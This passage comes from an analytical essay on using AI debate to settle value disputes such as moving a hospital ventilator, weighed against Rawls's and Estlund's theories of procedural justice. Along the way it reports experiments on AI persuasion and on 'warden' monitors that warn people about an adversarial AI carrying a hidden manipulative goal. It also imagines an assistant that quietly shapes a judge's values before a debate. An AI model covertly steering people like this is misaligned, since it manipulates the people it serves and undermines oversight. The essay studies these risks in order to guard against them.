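| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | About 13 points |

The elite debaters included four world champions, who had time to prepare and could win cash bonuses. The coaching let them practise against the AI system that had beaten them. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who had talked to the AI system gave 21.3 pence more on average than the control group, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more.

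Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the accuracy of the persuaders' factual claims. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate (the correlation was 0.05). A hospital that waited for its judges to complain would therefore miss most false claims, and probably most manipulation that used only true claims.

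These experiments measured persuasion, so the 13-point change does not show that anyone was manipulated. Some people may have changed their minds because they learned something relevant. The persuaders also had no opponent, whereas in a debate a similarly persuasive system would argue the other side.

Limits on the debaters may help. When the researchers held the AI systems to roughly the message length and response time of the human debaters, the systems were no more persuasive than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). A debate protocol could easily impose such limits on both sides, and an auditor could confirm them from the transcript.

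### Warnings from a third party

Another AI system could watch for manipulation and warn the judge. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested this with 120 people, who each made four decisions after talking to an AI system. They chose a job candidate, an investment and a business strategy, and decided how much access to give a coding assistant. In two of the four conversations, chosen at random, the system had a hidden goal that conflicted with the person's task. In the other two it was simply helpful. Half of the design included a "warden", a weaker model that read the conversation and could send the person private advice but couldn't block anything.

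People made the decision the adversarial system was steering them toward 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% with it. The first figure includes people who would have made that decision anyway, so it overstates how many the system steered, but the 35-point fall comes from directly comparing groups with and without the warden. When the system was helpful, the warden lowered the rate of right decisions by 8.6 points on average.

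If debate is an imperfect procedure, operators can weigh a warden's benefits against its harms. Suppose each percentage point counts as one decision gained or lost per hundred. A warden that prevents 35 bad decisions in every 100 manipulative conversations, but causes 8.6 in every 100 honest ones, does more good than harm if more than about 20% of conversations are manipulative. Wachowiak and colleagues also ran thousands of simulated conversations in which AI systems took the human's place. There, the warden reduced the adversary's success from 34.7% to 12.3%, but cut the helpful system's success by 14.8 points. On those figures, a warden would do more good than harm only if more than about 40% of conversations were manipulative.

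The warden did worst on the hiring decision, which was the most like a debate about values because people had to weigh one candidate's strengths against another's. The adversary's success fell by only 19 points, which was not statistically significant, and the warden too often misclassified honest discussion of trade-offs as steering. The ventilator debate consists largely of trade-offs, so a warden might raise many false alarms there.

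A warning is also weak evidence that a particular debate was manipulated. In the simulations, wardens sent more than twice as many high-risk warnings in conversations with an adversary as in honest ones. If a warning is twice as likely in a manipulated debate as in an honest one, and one debate in ten is manipulated, a debate with a warning has only about an 18% chance of being manipulated. An auditor could use warnings to choose which debates to examine, but should not void a verdict because of one.

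The simulation results for weak wardens are more encouraging. Wardens no more capable than the simulated person reduced the adversary's success to 13.5%, compared with 10.8% for wardens as capable as the adversary. So a hospital might be able to use an older, better understood model to watch stronger debaters.

In AI debate, the opponent can warn the judge about manipulation, but it gains from making false accusations. A warden also warns the judge, but has no reward for either side winning. It may still be biased, and Wachowiak and colleagues worry that it could be more suspicious of some people's values than of others'. If debate is a pure procedure, the warden is one more influence on the judge, so operators would have to certify that it treats both positions equally. They could swap the positions in test transcripts and compare how often the warden warns about each.

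### Influence before the debate begins

Influence is hardest to detect when it breaks none of the listed conditions. Suppose the judge has used an AI assistant at work for a year. Its advice has been accurate and helpful, but it has regularly drawn attention to the benefits of giving scarce treatment to patients with the best chances. The judge comes to the ventilator debate already inclined to move the machine. The debaters are equally able, the wording is neutral, nobody uses a hidden channel, and the judge listens carefully to both sides.

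Gorin describes a similar case in which someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months' time, and meanwhile gives you sensible advice and sound arguments so that you will trust them. They then have to leave the country and never tell the lie. Gorin thinks that if you later found the plan in their journal, you could reasonably conclude that they had been manipulating you all along, even though every reason they gave you was a good one.

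The theorems about perfect procedures do not protect against manipulation of the judge. If the assistant changed the judge's answers before the debate, the theorems' guarantee still holds, and the verdict accurately reflects the values the judge acquired from the assistant.

If debate is an imperfect procedure, the auditor might find the influence by sorting the judge's errors by the position they favour rather than by debater. When each debater argues for every position equally often, a judge who favours one position will make errors that split about evenly between the debaters. But suppose that on many of the planted questions, one answer supports giving treatment to the patients with the best chances, and 31 of 40 errors favour that answer. The judge is then probably leaning towards a position rather than a debater. The auditor would still have to find out whether this came from the assistant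 or from the judge's own experience, for instance by comparing judges the hospital had randomly assigned to use the assistant with judges who had worked without it.

If debate is a pure procedure, the verdict of a judge who was manipulated beforehand stands as long as the debate met the conditions already listed. Operators could add a condition about the judge's past, much as Rawls required fair background circumstances for gambling. But parents, teachers, colleagues and newspapers have shaped every judge's values, so a rule against all earlier influence would disqualify everyone. A narrower rule could bar influence by anyone with a stake in the verdict, including the company that built the debaters. Judges would then have to declare which AI systems they had used, and operators would need records of what those systems had told the judges.

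A waiting period might weaken recent influence, though a judge who talks to an assistant every working day would never have one. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments rated their views again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI systems' average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, a remaining effect that could be due to chance. However, most people had only one or a few conversations, and researchers do not yet know whether repeated ones would have a more lasting effect.

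The disclosure test is inconclusive here. After learning what the assistant had been doing, the judge might say that its reasons were good and that they still agree with them. The judge would then pass the test, but Gorin would still say that someone could have manipulated them if whoever set up the assistant cared only about winning later debates. The year's advice may also have produced the judge's agreement, so asking the judge again would not settle the matter. A hospital that bought its debaters and its staff's everyday assistant from the same company could not rule out this kind of influence from debate records alone, even complete ones.

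## What if a debate is partly pure and partly imperfect, or nobody knows which?

A debate about values may mix Rawls's kinds of procedural justice. An independent standard might rule out some answers but leave several others open, and a fair debate could then decide among them. People may also be unable to tell whether a standard exists. Operators would then have to decide when to reopen a verdict without knowing which kind of procedure produced it.

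### Choosing within a range

Rawls limited his use of pure procedure. He wanted institutions whose results would be just, whatever they turned out to be, but only "within a certain range". One of his examples is how much a society should save for later generations, where his principle excludes extreme rates but does not set a specific rate.

Suppose the principle rules out saving less than 5% or more than 25% of national income, and a legislature votes for 12%. That law is just if a just constitution gives the legislature this power. A law that set the rate at 40% would be unjust even if the vote was fair. An official who imposed 12% without a vote could not defend it by saying that the legislature might have chosen the same figure. Rawls calls this quasi-pure procedural justice. In the ventilator case, the permitted range might include moving the machine, leaving it where it is and holding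 a lottery, but not selling it to the highest bidder.

A range can exist because the principles of justice leave several options open, as they do with savings, or because one option is best but nobody can show which, since the answer depends on disputed evidence. Rawls thinks the second situation is common in economic policy. He lets the legislature decide in both situations but describes the result differently. In section 31 he writes that all the institutions within the range are equally just. In section 54 he calls the majority's decision "practically authoritative, though not definitive", and adds that it does not literally define the right result.

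The reason for the range affects whether it makes sense to reopen a verdict. Better evidence could show that the debate chose wrongly if the original evidence was merely unclear, but no later discovery could show this if the principles leave the choice open.

### What a majority vote can settle

Rawls supports majority rule because he thinks it is the best available way to get just laws, and because it treats people as equals. He rejects the idea that whatever the majority wants is right. Outvoted citizens should normally obey the law, but they do not have to agree with it.

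Rawls contrasts an ideal legislature with an ideal market. Buyers and sellers in a perfectly competitive market can all pursue their own advantage, and the result will still be efficient. He knew of no similar way to get just laws from selfish legislators. Each legislator has to try to work out what justice requires, and even then the vote is only an estimate of it.

In AI debate, the debaters compete to win, like firms in a market, and the designers hope that this competition will reveal the truth. But the judge has to weigh the reasons conscientiously, like Rawls's legislator. If Rawls is right, rules that keep the competition fair cannot make up for a judge who is not trying to find the just answer.

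Rawls would also give confident voters no extra weight, because he doubts that confidence makes even a rational and impartial person more likely to be right. But in the experiments on unfamiliar technologies, the more confident human judges were more often correct on factual questions. Nobody has shown the same for judgements about values. A hospital could therefore weight a panel's votes by confidence when the panel estimates survival chances, but count them equally when it chooses between permissible answers.

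### Verdicts that bind even when they are wrong

Estlund's own theory of democracy, epistemic proceduralism, explains how a verdict can bind people even if it is mistaken. His model is a jury trial. A jailer should not free a convicted prisoner he is sure is innocent, and a vigilante should not punish an acquitted defendant he is sure is guilty. If only correct verdicts were binding, everyone could act on their own opinion of each case. Estlund thinks a verdict binds people partly because trials, with their evidence and cross-examination, tend to reach the right answer, unlike a coin toss.

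If debates had the same kind of authority, a nurse who disagreed with a verdict should not secretly return the ventilator to the first patient, though she could still believe the verdict was wrong. Estlund rejects Jean-Jacques Rousseau's view that citizens who lose a properly conducted vote should conclude that they were mistaken.

To explain why, Estlund imagines a deck of 1,000 cards, each with a moral claim on it. You know that 999 of the claims are true. You have no firm view on whether physician-assisted suicide is ever permissible, and you draw a card that says it sometimes is. Estlund doubts that you now have a good reason to make the claim your own moral judgement, because the card doesn't explain what makes the claim correct. He admits that this is puzzling, since it seems odd to accept that a claim is almost certainly true without believing it. Even so, a reason to comply with a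 decision is different from a reason to agree with it. Developers who train an AI system on judges' verdicts need a reason to agree with the verdicts, because they are teaching the system to give them as its own answers.

Estlund's theory also has limits, though he does not say exactly where they are. A majority cannot take away a minority's right to vote, and no vote could justify boiling criminals in oil. Rawls gives two conditions for accepting unjust laws in a nearly just society. Over time, the burden of injustice should fall fairly evenly on different groups, and it should not be too heavy in any particular case. A mistaken ventilator verdict could kill someone, which seems to fail the second condition. Hospitals could still argue that they have to use some procedure and that every feasible one leads to fatal mistakes.

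A debate would also have to be better than random. Estlund thinks a good procedure should do what justice requires and avoid what justice forbids, but need not do everything that justice permits. If the hospital considers four answers and three are permissible, picking one at random would give a permissible answer 75% of the time, so a debate would have to do so more often than that to be better than random at avoiding forbidden answers.

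Researchers have not measured how often debates about values reach forbidden answers. Estlund also requires that people with different reasonable views be able to accept that the procedure tends to be right. A hospital might be able to show that the procedure tends to be right about survival estimates, but it has no comparable evidence about the first patient's claim.

Peter would not require a debate to tend toward outcomes that meet an independent standard, because her account of legitimacy does not rely on such a standard. *Politics Must Get it Right Sometimes* argues in reply that purely procedural theories of legitimacy fail, and that Peter's theory cannot answer the objections to them.

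### A standard for patterns of verdicts

Some standards rule out a pattern of answers without ruling out any particular answer. In the résumé experiment in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, for example, nobody knows whom to hire, but the applicant's name should not affect the answer. Irving and Askell call this standard a partial source of truth and suggest adding a few steps of debate to such decisions, because an argument that relied on the name might strike some judges as obviously racist.

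If every question has one right answer and changing only the patients' names changes the verdict, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong. If a range of answers is permissible, a single such change is much weaker evidence that something went wrong, because two fair debates about exactly the same case could also end differently. The hospital would then have to look for a tendency across many debates.

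Suppose the hospital holds 100 debates in which the first patient has one name and 100 in which the patient has another, with everything else the same. Judges move the ventilator in 60 of the first set and 45 of the second. A gap at least this large would happen by chance about 3% of the time. All 200 verdicts could be permissible, yet the name has probably influenced some of them. The hospital could not tell which ones, so it would have to repeat the debates without names.

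People agree less about other characteristics, such as age. Some think a patient's age should matter only as far as it affects the chance of survival, while others think it also matters because a younger patient has more life to lose. A hospital that tested for the influence of age in the same way would first have to decide whether that influence was a fault.

### Splitting the ventilator question

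A hospital could divide the ventilator question into three tasks:

1. It estimates each patient's chance of survival, using a procedure like a trial with a measured error rate.
2. It rules out some answers in advance, such as selling the machine or choosing by race.
3. It holds a fair debate to choose between the remaining answers.

The second task is the hardest, because the two sides disagree about what belongs on the list. Someone who believes the first patient has a claim to the machine may think moving it is forbidden. Someone who thinks the order of arrival has no moral weight may believe the doctors must move it. Neither would accept that the debate was a choice between two permissible answers.

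Rawls's test is whether people conscientiously trying to follow the principles of justice could reasonably favour an option. Doctors' organisations and the public are each divided over moving ventilators, which is some evidence that both answers pass, though not conclusive, because an unjust option can also be popular. *Justice After Identity* (2026) raises a similar problem for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. It argues that alignment needs a procedure for "distinguishing legitimate pluralism from preventable harm". The hospital could hold a debate about what belongs on the list, but that debate could also go wrong, and there are no known correct answers to check it against.

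Rawls's account of quasi-pure procedure also concerns laws and policies rather than individual cases. He imagines people settling different questions in stages, learning at each stage only what they need to know. The people who make laws know general facts about their society but not their own place in it. Judges and officials, who know all the facts, then apply the laws to particular cases.

A hospital could follow this order by holding the debate about values before any patient needs a ventilator. The judge would know how many machines the hospital has and how often it runs short, but not who the patients will be. The verdict would be a general rule, which doctors would later apply to the survival estimates. This would prevent debaters from exploiting the judge's sympathy for a particular patient and leave time to check the verdict before anyone's life depended on it.

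### Do facts and values separate so cleanly?

Irving and Askell think people cannot cleanly separate facts from values when they build machine learning models. For example, a system must recognise gender accurately to follow a rule that mentions it, and they cite a test in which several commercial programs misclassified the gender of about 1% of white men but up to 34% of Black women. Similarly, if a hospital's model was accurate on average but underestimated survival for one group of patients, the factual part of the procedure would already treat that group unfairly.

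Survival itself can mean different things. Suppose the new patient has an 80% chance of leaving hospital and a 30% chance of living another five years, while the first patient's chances are 20% and 15%. The new patient's advantage is 60 percentage points on one measure and 15 on the other, so someone has to decide which measure matters before the supposedly factual debate begins.

A factual mistake can also change which answers appear permissible. Suppose the hospital's rule lets doctors move the ventilator only if the new patient's chance of leaving hospital is at least 40 percentage points higher than the current patient's. With estimates of 20% for the current patient and 80% for the new one, the rule allows the move. If the new patient's chance is really 50%, the rule forbids it. A debate that relied on the wrong estimate could be otherwise fair and still end in a forbidden answer.

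The division into three tasks is still useful because it shows which parts of the decision the hospital can test. The hospital should separately record value judgements, such as the choice of a survival measure, so that people who disagree can find them.

### The cost of choosing the wrong model

If operators treat an imperfect debate as pure, its mistakes become final. If judges were wrong in 25 of 100 debates, a hospital that checked only whether the debates were fair would let all 25 mistakes stand and tell the people harmed that a fair debate had made the verdicts right.

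The opposite mistake lets an auditor replace a fair verdict with a personal opinion. Suppose 100 fair debates could permissibly end either way, and judges choose to move the ventilator in 60 of them. An auditor who thinks doctors should never move it would report 60 errors, while one who thinks they always should would report 40. Both would be measuring how often the judges disagreed with them. They would report the same figures if there were a right answer, so their reports would not show which model was correct.

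Overruling a fair verdict can do significant harm even if both answers were permissible, because the result of a pure or quasi-pure procedure is justified partly by people having actually carried it out. If a patient lost the ventilator because an auditor overruled the judge, the patient would have lost it to one person's preference.

The size of each risk depends on how much power the reviewer has. Suppose that, when there is a right answer, the judge finds it 75% of the time and the reviewer finds it 80% of the time, independently. They will disagree in 35 of every 100 debates. If the reviewer always prevails, the reviewer corrects 20 mistakes and introduces 15 new ones, a net gain of five right answers. If there is no right answer before the debate, the reviewer has overruled 35 fair verdicts.

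If a wrong verdict and an overruled fair verdict are equally bad, the hospital should give the reviewer this power only if it is more than 87.5% sure that an independent standard exists. At 87.5%, the expected gain and loss are equal (0.875 × 5 = 0.125 × 35). If a wrong verdict is seven times as bad as an overruled fair one, the threshold falls to 50%. A reviewer who could act only on faults others can confirm, such as a misread record, would overrule far fewer fair verdicts. A hospital that does not know which model is right should therefore limit the grounds for review rather than choose between full review and none.

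### When to reopen a verdict

The models lead to different rules for reopening a verdict. If debate is imperfect, the hospital should ask whether it has found good evidence that the verdict is wrong, or a fault in the debate that could have changed it. If debate is pure, only a breach of the fair conditions is a reason to reopen, and the remedy is a new debate rather than the opposite verdict. If debate is quasi-pure, the hospital must also check that the verdict is within the permissible range.

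| What the hospital discovers | If debate is imperfect | If debate is pure | If debate is quasi-pure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A survival estimate was wrong | Reopen if the correct figure could change the verdict | The verdict stands, unless the fair conditions required accurate figures | Check which answers are still permissible, and hold a new debate if the error could have mattered |
| A debater secretly had information about the judge | Reopen if it could have changed the verdict | Void the verdict and hold a new debate | Void the verdict and hold a new debate |
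| The verdict breaks a moral limit set in advance | Reverse it, if the limit is correct | The verdict stands, because no independent standard limits it | Set it aside and choose between the permissible answers |
| A reviewer would have given the first patient's claim more weight | Treat this as evidence of a mistake | The verdict stands | The verdict stands if it is within the range |

A new moral argument is harder to classify. If debate is imperfect, an important argument that neither debater raised is a good reason to reopen the verdict. If debate is pure, the omission matters only if it broke a condition, such as the rule that debaters must address every serious position. If debate is quasi-pure, the hospital should reopen the verdict when the argument shows that the chosen answer was never permissible. If the argument only makes another permissible answer more attractive, it is a reason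 to reconsider the policy for future patients.

The hospital needs to limit when a debate can be reopened, whichever model is right. Suppose judges are right 75% of the time, and the side that loses the first debate can demand new ones until it wins or until there have been five. A side that wins the first debate would then have to win the other four too. Even if the judges' mistakes were independent, the right answer would win only about 49% of the time, compared with 75% after a single debate. If debate is pure, repeated debates give the losing side extra chances that the winning side never gets. The hospital should require a specific reason to reopen a debate, and decide beforehand whether a new verdict replaces the old one or counts alongside it.

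### Checks that serve both models

Some checks are useful whichever model is right. One is to look for hidden channels, an advantage from speaking order and biased wording, which make a debate unfair and can also make its verdict less reliable. Another is to change the patients' names and see whether the verdict changes, provided everyone agrees that the names should not matter. A complete record of what the debaters and judge saw helps an auditor trace an error or prove a breach.

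Other checks make sense only if there is an independent standard. They include planting moral questions with known answers and comparing a verdict with what the judge thinks after months of reflection. Adding judges to improve accuracy also assumes such a standard, although a larger panel might be fairer for other reasons.

Only a pure or quasi-pure debate requires proof that it took place and that its verdict determined what the doctors did. Agreeing on the rules beforehand also matters more in a pure procedure, because the losing side has no independent correct answer to appeal to.

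*Measuring the right thing* (2025) favours measuring procedures and outcomes separately, for now, when assessing an AI system's effects on people. Assessors could measure outcomes alone if a procedure is just only because it produces the right kinds of outcome often enough, but philosophers disagree about how the two are related. A hospital that does not know which model is right has the same reason to report the fairness of its debates and their error rates separately. A single combined score could hide an unfair debate behind good accuracy on factual questions.

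A hospital can deliberate further while writing its policy, but it may have less than an hour to decide once two patients need the same machine. Reopening a verdict cannot help a patient who has already died, so the hospital should complete the checks that serve both models before the doctors act.
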